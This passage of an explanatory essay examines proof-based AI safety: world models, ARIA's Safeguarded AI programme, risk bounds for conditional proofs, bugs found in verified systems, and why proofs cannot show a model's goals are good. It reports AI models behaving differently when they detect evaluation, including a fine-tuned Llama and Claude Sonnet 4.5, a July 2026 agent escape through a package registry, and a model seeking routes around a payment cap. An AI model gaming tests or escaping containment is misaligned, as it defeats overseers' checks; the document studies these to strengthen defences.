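- how different human bodies respond over months or years, including those of people who are already ill or immune
- how an infection would spread, which depends on travel, medicine and behaviour
- what customers might do with the product, by accident or on purpose.

Biologists are far from a complete model of even the third and fourth items. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single "minimal" cell, which has two billion atoms and is much simpler than a human cell. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, so simulating one body for a year would mean covering about 10¹⁸ times as many cell-minutes, even if human cells were no more complicated.

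The starting state is also unknown. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that must be observed. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about one-millionth of a brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

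A machine with a more modest specification needs much less of this:

| Claim about the machine | What the proof has to describe |
|---|---|
| Its products never harm anyone | Everything in the list above |
| It never makes a sequence from a fixed list of pathogens | The list, the rule for matching sequences to it, and the machine |
| It makes only sequences that a safety committee has signed | The signature scheme and the machine |

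Dalrymple and colleagues mention proving the claim about a fixed list as a task that could bring benefits soon. Omohundro has argued for the version with signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The machine's software would test the signature before each job, and a proof would show that no sequence of requests gets an unsigned job past the test. This proof closely resembles the payment proof. Omohundro adds sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's own keys, so that nobody can bypass the test by opening the case.

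The claim about signatures involves no biology because the committee judges which sequences are safe. If it approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it and the theorem will still be true. The proof also assumes that nobody has stolen the committee's key and that nobody can buy a machine without these controls. Still, people could check these assumptions, and today anyone can buy a machine with no such controls for a few thousand dollars.

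### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's detailed 2024 critique of both papers drew long replies from Omohundro and others. Dickson starts from the claim that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove anything about a real body or city.

Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday matter, since the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's general relativity together account for every experiment at ordinary energies. Others in the discussion disputed this. Even if Omohundro is right, the theory does not help much with a virus, because nobody can calculate how a body behaves from how its particles behave. One critic pointed out that someone who knew only the fundamental theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict in detail how it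 freezes under pressure. Engineers and biologists mostly work with rules they have measured at a higher level than that of particles.

A better reply is that a proof does not always require a simulation. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m and the spring has stiffness k, then

ma = −kx

where x is the weight's distance from its resting point and a is its acceleration. With v for its speed in the direction of x, its total energy is

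E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The rate at which E changes is mva + kxv, or v(ma + kx). This is 0, because ma = −kx. The energy therefore never changes, and since ½kx² can't be larger than E,

|x| ≤ √(2E/k)

This limit holds forever, even though nobody has calculated where the weight will be at any moment. It also partly answers Dickson's objection about unmeasured starting conditions, because it requires only an upper limit on the starting energy, not an exact measurement of position or speed.

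The spring is an example of conservative over-approximation, in which the verifier proves the specification for every state in a set wide enough to include the real one. The wider the set, the more safe actions the verifier will fail to approve. Nobody knows of a simple quantity like energy that keeps an infection in a human body within limits. If a world model allowed for every immune system consistent with current knowledge, the verifier would probably reject almost every new viral sequence, including those needed for vaccines.

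Omohundro accepts this drawback. He thinks that when nobody can tell whether something is safe, its makers should be "incredibly conservative" and should have to show that it is. For the DNA machine, this leads back to a list of approved sequences chosen by human experts.

Dickson also pointed out that nobody has proved that a drone will never hurt anyone or that a self-driving car will never crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money. Engineers did use a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the tool checked only for errors in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

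Omohundro's answer was that engineers build safe bridges by following design rules. If the rules were written in Lean, a proof could show that a particular design follows them, so nobody would have to take the designer's word for it. Design theory has made bridges safer. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade.

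The proof would show only that the design follows the rules, and the evidence that the rules are good comes from a long history of bridges that stayed up. That evidence is weaker when the designer may be hostile. One critic said that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably design one that obeyed every rule and still fell, by looking for cases the rule writers had not considered. Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice would not withstand powerful AI adversaries. He wants new rules and proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversary. That requires working out what those adversaries can do, which is hard if they include AI systems more capable than any that exist today.

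Collision avoidance for aircraft is a closer precedent. In 2015, researchers published a formal verification of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. The verification covers the motion of real aircraft, which shows that proofs about physical outcomes are possible. But it covers only part of the problem, and it assumes that aircraft follow the system's advice and have no mechanical faults.

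Some supporters replied that the approach does not promise certainty, since a specification can allow a small probability of harm. Dickson doubted that this helps with the worst threats, where one failure may be too many. A limit of one in 10,000 for each order would allow 100 harmful products in a million orders. Dickson also expected a weak bound to need almost as much modelling as a strong one. That seems right for a new virus, but less so for mechanical parts, whose failure rates engineers can measure.

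Another of Dickson's objections applies even to the machine that checks signatures. A buyer who receives a valid proof about a design still has to find out whether the machine in the laboratory matches that design, with no faulty parts or hidden changes. Omohundro's answer is tamper-sensing hardware and trustworthy records of how each part was made and maintained. These measures would make fraud harder, but someone would still have to inspect the factory and test the sensors.

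### Breadth and feasibility

Much of the dispute is about how much the proposals claim. Tegmark and Omohundro's paper suggests that software could refuse to design a virus unless it was "provably safe for humans", and Dickson argued that such a proof was out of reach. Omohundro replied that the idea was to secure the machines, not to have formal methods do "magical" things such as determining which DNA sequences are safe. Dickson's figures about cells and brains are a strong argument against the paper's claim but hardly affect the one in Omohundro's reply.

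Dalrymple and colleagues also make both ambitious and modest claims. They hope AI will verifiably stabilise the climate, but say that partial successes such as secure sensors and remote off-switches would be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail. They present their approach as one part of a portfolio that also includes testing. A reader can accept the modest claims without accepting that proof is the only path to safe AI.

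Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the claim. One is whether people can write world models of complicated systems that are broad enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that they can, at least for the worst dangers. They reason that an AI system could seize control only if it could make complicated plans that reliably worked, and that such plans can work only if the world is predictable enough to model.

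This argument is weaker than it looks, because a proof of safety has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs to predict the results of only one. An AI system's knowledge of the world may also be in a form that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to write world models, but it doesn't show that they will be accurate enough.

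They also propose monitoring the system in use and switching to a safe backup if the world model turns out to be wrong. This could work for a power grid, where engineers can compare predictions with measurements every second. It would help little with a claim about the health effects of synthetic DNA, because the product would have left the laboratory before anyone noticed that the model was wrong.

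The same problem arises between computer systems. One programmer asked how anyone could prove that a program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The proof would need a description of that server and of every other system the program might contact. Here the obstacle is practical, because the server, unlike a human body, has source code, which is exact and finite. Proofs like those for libsignal show that AI can now help verify such code.

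Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with modelling and specification, at least until AI surpassed human experts. AI did help with the proofs of 2026, but they provide little evidence about its ability to help with modelling and specification, because they concerned processors and protocols that people had designed and described in manuals.

Companies may not adopt such systems, because one that deploys only what it can prove safe may lose business to one that does not. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that much of the cost comes at the start, and that once people have good specifications and tools, each new system should be cheap to verify. But Omohundro said that his designs for a peaceful future require every AI system to run on a single proven infrastructure, and that an AI hiding outside it is potentially a huge problem.

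### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, set out to test these ideas in 2024. David Dalrymple was the first director of its Safeguarded AI programme. His plan, or "thesis", centred on a workflow called a gatekeeper:

1. AI models and human experts write a world model and a safety specification together, and people review every change.
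2. Developers train an AI system for a task, such as balancing an electricity grid, in a way that makes it easier to verify.
3. Another AI model looks for a proof that, from every starting condition in a defined set, the probability of an unsafe outcome is no more than some small percentage.
4. A verified proof checker tests the proof, and the system goes into use only if the proof passes.

Dalrymple designed the programme to answer three objections: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that AI trained to meet such a specification could not compete economically, and that businesses would use ordinary AI anyway. It aimed for a demonstration in at least one field where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

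The thesis also had a political aim. A simplified game-theory model suggested that rival powers could have reason to agree to use superhuman AI only inside such safeguards if the work took less than 15 years and the safeguarded AI captured more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

By April 2025, nine British teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Seven months later, ARIA cancelled the £18 million part of the programme that would have trained verifiable AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than expected and that ordinary models would probably soon have many of the abilities that the money was meant to develop.

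ARIA later also dropped the planned second round of physical applications because, according to its *Safeguarded AI* overview page, progress had disproved the programme's assumption that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

The second thesis, published in May 2026 by Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, differs from the first in several ways:

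| | First thesis, 2024 | Second thesis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | A gatekeeper for powerful AI systems | Open-source tools that help AI agents produce verified software, hardware and models |
| First applications | Electricity, supply chains, clinical trials and telecommunications | Cybersecurity, with physical systems later |
| How it would reduce the danger from AI | International agreement to use powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper | Infrastructure that is harder to attack |
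| Training of verifiable AI systems | £18 million | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |

Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which set out to prove that an AI system will do no harm, has therefore largely moved to using AI to protect other things from attack. This is close to the modest version of the claim that Omohundro defended, and the early work is in a field where people can describe systems exactly.

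ARIA's change is not strong evidence for Dickson's view, because it was not a response to world models failing. But it does mean the original plan has not been fully tested. The cancelled work was supposed to show whether AI trained to be verifiable could compete with ordinary AI, and that question remains open.

ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the internet instead of through dedicated wires. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes a plan for teams to work in eight-week cycles, with independent attackers testing what they build in each one. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page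 also lists an open call for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

Results on physical systems are still preliminary. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many theoretical projects, some finished and some ongoing, meant to produce a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. Two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that never increases as a system runs, such as the energy of a weight on a spring, so engineers can use it to prove that the system stays within safe limits. Combining these functions could let them prove that a large system is stable by using proofs about its parts.

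Of the projects that ARIA describes in detail, the supply-chain project is the closest to practical use. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses for AI. The team is now working with companies to build and test AI systems for these uses, but ARIA does not describe any that already run under a proved guarantee.

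## How much confidence a conditional proof gives

Anyone deciding whether to switch on a system needs an estimate of the total risk. A conditional guarantee limits the risk only while its assumptions hold, so the estimate must also include the chance that they don't.

### The ε + δ bound

Let H be the event that a system causes harm over some period, such as a year, and let A be the event that all the assumptions hold for that period. Harm can occur with the assumptions true or with at least one of them false, so

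P(H) = P(H | A) P(A) + P(H | ¬A) P(¬A)

where P(H | A) is the probability of harm if the assumptions hold and P(H | ¬A) is the probability of harm if they don't. Suppose a proof shows that P(H | A) is at most ε, and the assumptions fail with probability δ. The proof gives no information about P(H | ¬A), which could be as high as 1. Since P(A) is also at most 1,

P(H) ≤ ε + δ

For the payment cap, ε is 0 because overspending is impossible if the assumptions hold. A probabilistic guarantee, such as Dalrymple's limit of one in 10,000, has a larger ε. If the assumptions contradict each other, they cannot all hold, so δ is 1 and the bound is useless.

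Suppose ε is one in a billion and δ is 1%. The bound is then 1.0000001%. Years of further work on the proof might reduce ε to 0, but the bound would still be 1%. Halving δ instead would reduce the bound to about 0.5%.

In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) derive essentially the same bound for expert judgements. They had seen engineers reason that someone who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses can safely treat the rate as one in 1,000. But the remaining 1% of probability might all fall on the system failing every time, which would make the chance of failure on the next use just over 1%, ten times the supposedly cautious figure. To justify one in 1,000, the expert would need, for example, 99.91% confidence that the true rate is below one in 10,000.

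Most guarantees have several assumptions. The chance that at least one of them fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances of failing, which mathematicians call the union bound:

δ ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

For twenty assumptions that are each 99.9% likely to hold, δ is therefore at most 2%, however the failures are related. It is 1.98% if the failures are independent and only 0.1% if they always occur together.

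The sum also shows where more work would help. Suppose the firm with the payment program puts the chance that the computer doesn't run the program as described at 0.1%, the chance of a wrong clock at 0.5%, and the chance that the AI model can reach another payment channel at 3%. The bound is 3.6%. An audit of the model's credentials that cut the last figure to 0.5% would lower the bound to 1.1%, while a perfect clock would lower it only to 3.1%.

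### False assumptions that do no harm

The bound can be much too pessimistic, because it counts every false assumption as a disaster. If somebody resets the firm's clock on a day when its bills come to $400, an assumption has failed but the firm has not overspent. Let h be the chance of harm when an assumption is false. The bound then becomes

P(H) ≤ ε + hδ

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this reasoning to scientific reports about possible catastrophes, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. They assume a one-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure and about a thousandth of the plain ε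 + δ bound.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted.

They also distinguish three ways an argument can go wrong: the background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may not fit the case, or the calculations may contain a mistake. Calculation mistakes are common even when lives depend on the answer. The studies they cite suggest that hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time. A proof checker removes nearly all doubt about the calculations, but it doesn't reduce doubts about the theory or the model.

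### Probabilities and attackers

A figure for δ is easiest to defend when failures happen by chance and somebody has counted them. A manufacturer can measure how often its memory chips flip a bit in normal use. But that rate doesn't predict what happens when an attacker flips bits deliberately, as in Rowhammer.

Other assumptions do not involve chance. The AI model either can or cannot reach a saved credit card, so "97% likely" describes only the firm's knowledge. A model looking for a way around the cap may find the card and use it, which pushes h close to 1. An attacker can also examine all twenty assumptions in a list and needs only one to be false.

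The probabilities in a safety argument against a capable adversary are usually rough judgements. They can still help people decide which assumption to work on next, but they are a poor basis for telling the public that the risk is below one in a million. If the argument rests on twenty assumptions, their failure probabilities would have to average less than one in 20 million, and nobody could gather enough evidence to show that a credential audit is that reliable. Even a rough figure may be hard to justify for claims that depend on a disputed world model.

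### Where verified systems have failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers and has to keep them consistent when messages go missing or arrive twice. The rules for doing this, called the protocol, are notoriously hard to program correctly.

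| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | |
| Shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new copy, so a crash in between lost both |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program was correct, whatever it did |

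Most of these bugs came from a few hundred lines of code at the edge of the verified part. Verdi's shim layer treated each network read as a whole request, so the server crashed when a read returned only part of one. It also used line breaks to separate commands without checking for line breaks inside them, so a user could hide a second command in the first. Another crash happened in code generated from a verified function. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover memory use, and the code ran out of memory when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

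The researchers demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program to switch off its protection against repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved.

The zero in the table is good evidence that the proofs worked, because the researchers spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for protocol bugs. They found 12 of them in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals, since the verified systems were research prototypes with far fewer features.

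Tests of compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, gave a similar result. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used.

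One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, the part that first reads the program, which the proof did not cover. Two other bugs arose because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. Those did less damage because the next tool rejected the faulty instructions.

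Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimiser, although the optimiser of every other compiler they tested had bugs. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. The researchers used six years of processor time to test the early 2011 version and found no more cases where it produced wrong code. John Regehr, one of the researchers, later wrote that gaining confidence in CompCert requires either checking its formal descriptions of C and the processor or comparing its output with that of other compilers, as he had done.

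In all four verified systems, something that users had to take on trust turned out to be wrong. An estimate of 0.1% for the chance of this would have been far too low. But many of the bugs had no effect until an unusual event such as a crash or a duplicated message, so h was probably low in ordinary use. An attacker could have caused some of those events, though.

### Where the risk goes after a proof

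Kang and Kim name four conditions that must hold before a proof of safety makes a deployed system safe:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The formal theory in which the proof is written is consistent.
- The definitions capture what people mean by safety.
- The schema is adequate. This is their term for the rules that link each symbol in the proof to something in the real system, such as which of its network connections count as inputs.

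The proof establishes none of these conditions, so the remaining risk is that one of them fails. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues reported fit roughly into the same list. Three were in the tools that run the checker, none in the theory, two in the definitions and 11 in the schema.

A consistent theory can prove some false statements, but it cannot prove that an unsafe program is safe. If a program is unsafe, some input makes it do something forbidden within a finite number of steps. The theory can verify that run by calculation, which proves that the program is unsafe. If the theory also proved that the program is safe, it would be inconsistent.

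Many proofs can share a checker, a theory and a set of definitions, so evidence about these builds up over time. But the schema has to fit one specific system, and attackers test it there. Kang and Kim classify the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents as a case where the schema did not fit. The tests treated the package registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the deployed registry could also be made to send requests to other servers. A proof about the system as tested would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

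### Gathering evidence for the assumptions

Engineers collect the evidence for assumptions in an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe how this works for systems such as aircraft controls. Engineers first look for hazards, and write requirements that would keep the system safe in its expected environment. They call the assumptions about that environment "often the most difficult and fault-prone aspects" of the whole project. The engineers then have to show three things:

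- *Intent*: the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements.
- *Correctness*: the program does what the specification demands.
- *Innocuity*: anything else in the program, such as an unused part of a software library, does no unacceptable harm.

A formal proof mostly supports the claim of correctness, so the assumptions about the environment need other evidence.

Tests aimed at the assumptions can provide some of that evidence. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that run the shim layer without the verified code. The tools duplicate and reorder messages, interrupt writes to the disk and make the operating system return errors. They detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but would probably find a smaller share in a new system, because the researchers designed them after studying these bugs. Still, testing a few hundred lines thoroughly is much easier than testing a whole system.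 The firm could test its own assumptions by moving its clock back and forth, sending two payment requests at once and trying to pay from the model's account by other routes.

Successful use is also evidence. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system's failure rate is below 0.0005 per use. Before anybody has used it, the chance of failure on the next use could be as high as 0.0105, since the system might be one that always fails. A single success rules that out. After n successes, a system that fails a fraction z of the time adds about

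0.01 × z(1 − z)ⁿ

to the risk, because it would have had to succeed n times in a row to remain a possibility. This is largest when z = 1/(n + 1), where it comes to roughly 0.0037/n. After 50 successes, the bound is therefore about 0.00057, 18 times lower than at the start.

More successes cannot lower this bound below the original 0.0005 unless the expert also thinks the system may have no faults. A formal proof is one of the few things that can justify that belief. If the expert puts the chance of a faultless system at 90%, 1,000 successes reduce the bound to 0.00003.

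Bloomfield and Rushby use similar reasoning to explain how airliners reach failure rates near one in a billion per hour. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. But if engineers are already 95% confident that the design has no faults, a given number of hours without failure can support a prediction for ten times as many hours. A new type of aircraft might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin, and each year of flying then supports the prediction for the next.

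Like the rule of three, these calculations assume that future use will resemble past use, so they offer little protection against a model or an attacker that is waiting for an opportunity.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

An assumption that was true when a proof was written can later become false. Gopinath met this problem in telephone networks, where each digital switch had a clock that drifted slightly. A mathematical argument could show that the clocks would stay close together, but only if the network's delays and connections were as the argument assumed. Gopinath concludes that a system must stay within the conditions under which its proof is valid, and proposes giving the software, its assumptions, its specification and its proof a common version number. Changing any of them would then require checking again that they fit together.

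Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes a prototype that automates part of this. It attaches each safety claim to a digital fingerprint of the exact model or dataset tested, along with the test results and conditions. Before a new version goes into use, software compares its claims with the developer's policy and blocks the release if any fall short. A retrained model has a different fingerprint, so the old model's results don't automatically apply to it. The method is less helpful when the software stays the same but its surroundings change, for example when an employee gives the model a new password.

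Monitoring during operation can catch some of those changes. The firm could compare its bank statement with the payment program's records each evening. If more money has left the account than the program sent, the assumption that there is no other channel is false. The firm should then stop relying on the $1,000 cap until it finds the cause, even if the day's total was only $300.

In aviation, airlines and manufacturers report incidents, investigators look for the cause, and the US regulator can order repairs or ground every aircraft of a type, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

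Withdrawal can also come too late, as with the 737 MAX, which was grounded only after two crashes had killed 346 people. Monitoring works best when the failure of an assumption tends to be visible before it causes serious harm, and when people can manage without the system while it is repaired. Bloomfield and Rushby say that learning from failures does not directly apply where a single failure would be irreversible, and they suggest looking for near misses in those cases.

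### Proof as one layer of defence

Bloomfield and Rushby do not think anyone currently understands trained networks well enough to assure them the way engineers assure aircraft software, and they consider the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. They recommend surrounding an AI system with several layers of simpler components that check its behaviour, in case one layer fails. Engineers can verify some of these components by conventional methods.

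Some advocates of formal methods for AI security take a similar view. They compare a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so that an attack succeeds only where the holes line up. Proving that a program meets its specification may make one slice nearly solid. The proof doesn't close the gap between the specification and the world, and attackers can exploit side channels that the specification doesn't mention, such as the time a computation takes. On this view, researchers should verify the software that an escaping AI would have to break through, and should not try to prove the AI itself correct.

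The benefit of a second layer depends on how its failures relate to those of the first:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails | first fails)

Suppose a verified containment layer fails with probability 1% and a sandbox around it fails with probability 5%. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.05%. If whatever defeats the containment layer always defeats the sandbox too, both fail with probability 1%, and the sandbox adds nothing. A skilled attacker makes the second case more likely, and so does a shared component, such as an operating system that both layers rely on.

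Designers of nuclear plants try to avoid shared weaknesses by building the layers of protection differently. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. Its main protection system ran on software and was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler backup system that used hardware instead of software. Regulators accepted the less strict requirement, and extensive tests later supported the new figure.

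## Why a proof cannot by itself show that a model's goals are good

A verified cap on payments holds whatever the AI model is trying to do. Many people want a stronger assurance, that the model is trying to do good things. A model's goals, here, are what it is disposed to bring about, including in situations nobody has tested. If developers could prove that a model's goals were good, they could safely give it much more freedom.

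### A derivation with two premises

To conclude that a model's goals are good, one needs to know what the goals are and that those goals are good. Call these the goal premise and the value premise. With g standing for everything the model is disposed to bring about, the argument takes a few lines of Lean:

```lean
theorem goals_good {Weights Goal : Type}
    (goalOf : Weights → Goal) (Good : Goal → Prop)
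    (w : Weights) (g : Goal)
    (goal_premise  : goalOf w = g)
    (value_premise : Good g) :
    Good (goalOf w) := by
  rw [goal_premise]
  exact value_premise
```

The proof is valid, but it works for any function `goalOf` and any property `Good`, so it would still be valid if `Good` meant "profitable" or "catastrophic". Everything the theorem implies about a real model comes from the two premises, and Lean checks neither of them.

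A researcher could try to turn the premises into theorems by defining their terms. They might define `goalOf` as the outcome the model produces most often in a certain simulation, and count a goal as `Good` if it is on a committee's approved list. A computer could then check both premises, but people would still have to decide whether the simulation reveals the model's goal and whether the committee chose well.

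Every proof about the real world depends on definitions in this way, including the proof of the payment cap. But a firm can check its bank statement to see whether $1,000 in the theorem corresponds to $1,000 in its account, while nobody has a comparable test for "goal" or "good".

### A formalisation of utility theory

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, uses Lean to formalise a famous result about preferences and then applies it to AI alignment. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the result in 1944. It concerns an agent that compares lotteries, each of which gives every possible outcome a probability. The agent's preferences must satisfy four axioms:

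- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent considers at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- *Continuity*: if q lies between p and r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and some mixture is worse.
- *Independence*: if p is better than q, it remains better when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery.

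The theorem states that such an agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility, meaning that some function u gives each outcome a number and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher average value of u. One constructs u by giving the best outcome 1 and the worst 0. Any other outcome gets the probability α at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability α and the worst otherwise.

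This theorem is about consistency. If an agent that maximises u satisfies the axioms, so does an agent that maximises −u, which has exactly the opposite preferences. An agent that prefers a plague to a cure can therefore be as consistent as one that prefers the cure.

Li adds alignment in a structure called `AlignedAIPreferences`. It contains the axioms, a record of human preferences, a utility function and these two requirements (≿ means "at least as good as" for the AI, and ≿ₕ means the same for humans):

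| Field | What the Lean code requires |
|---|---|
| `safetyConstraint` | If lottery p gives a catastrophe any chance, there is some q with q ≿ p |
| `deferencePrinciple` | If p ≿ₕ r implies q ≿ₕ r for every r, then p ≿ q |

The requirements are fields, like those of the trust bundle for the payment program, so anyone who applies the structure to an AI system has to prove that the system meets them. Li describes the listing as providing machine-checked guarantees, but it contains no theorem, so Lean can check only that the definition is well formed.

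The fields also fail to express what Li intended. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so `safetyConstraint` always holds with q = p, even for an AI that likes catastrophes best. `deferencePrinciple` is backwards. Let p be a lottery that always yields a plague and q one that always yields a cure. Humans who prefer the cure will rank it at least as high as anything they rank no higher than the plague. The field therefore requires the AI to rank the plague at least as high as the cure.

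Li's continuity axiom also contains a mistake. The usual version applies only when q is strictly worse than p and strictly better than r. Li's version also covers the case where q equals p, so it requires some mixture of p and the worse lottery r to be better than p. But Li derives from independence that p is better than any such mixture. These two claims contradict each other unless no lottery is better than any other, so the axioms as printed describe only agents that are indifferent between all outcomes, including the plague and the cure. If the usual axiom replaces Li's, an AI that preferred the plague could satisfy the whole structure, but one that shared the humans' preference could not.

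A later listing, about learning a reward from human comparisons, declares its main result as an axiom. The axiom states that any reward model that fits a non-empty dataset without direct contradictions has complete and transitive preferences. This is false as written, because the preference relation in the structure for reward models is only a default, and a user can replace it with one that holds for a single pair of different lotteries. That relation fits a dataset containing just this pair but isn't complete, so the axiom leads to a contradiction and can be used to prove anything.

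An expert could repair these mistakes, but the repaired structure would still take its requirements as assumptions. Its users would still decide which outcomes count as catastrophic and whose preferences count as human. To apply it to a trained network, someone would have to show that the network has those preferences.

### Different goals, same behaviour

The obvious evidence for what a model's goals are is how it behaves. Suppose a firm tests the model that approves its invoices on its whole archive, which ends in 2026, and consider two policies the model might be following:

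- Policy A approves an invoice if it matches an order.
- Policy B does the same until the end of 2026, and from then on also approves anything sent by one particular company.

The two policies give the same answers on the whole archive, and a larger archive from the same period would not tell them apart. They also satisfy the same theorems about invoices dated before 2027, even theorems that cover every possible invoice from those years.

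A proof that covered all dates could rule out policy B, but it would not show what the model's goal is. One model might approve the right invoices because its goal is for honest suppliers to be paid. Another might approve them because doing so keeps it in charge of the firm's money. If the models can only approve or reject, both make the same decision on every invoice. They might differ only when the firm also lets them choose suppliers. To rule out the second model with proofs about its behaviour, someone would have to specify the right behaviour for every situation it could meet, which would come close to writing down good values in full.

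Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls this problem normative indistinguishability and states it as a theorem. It has three assumptions:

- Evaluators observe the model in only a finite set of possible interactions.
- The model may respond to a signal z that is correlated with being tested, such as the style of the prompts.
- Two hypotheses about the model's values, θ and θ′, predict the same behaviour in all the tested interactions and different behaviour elsewhere.

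The conclusion is that no test based on those interactions can tell θ from θ′. For a given signal z, the probability of an interaction in which the evaluator sends o₁, o₂, … and the model answers a₁, a₂, … is the product, over all steps i, of

P(oᵢ | earlier steps) × π_θ(aᵢ | earlier steps, oᵢ, z)

where π_θ is the model's policy under hypothesis θ. The evaluator's part doesn't depend on the hypothesis, and by assumption the model's part is the same under θ′. Averaging over z changes nothing, so every possible set of test results is equally likely under both hypotheses. This is a worse position than the one covered by the rule of three, where more passed tests always support a stronger claim.

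The theorem assumes most of what it concludes, since its third assumption is that the two hypotheses agree on every test. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional limit and does not claim that alignment can never be verified. The theorem also gives no reason to think that a bad θ′ is likely. Any scientific theory has rivals that agree with all the observations so far, and scientists reasonably ignore most of them. The important question for AI is whether training produces models that behave differently when tested.

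Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply perfectly when the prompt stated that it was an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied this. A commercial model has shown something similar without anyone intending it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become much better at recognising tests, misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to reduce that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

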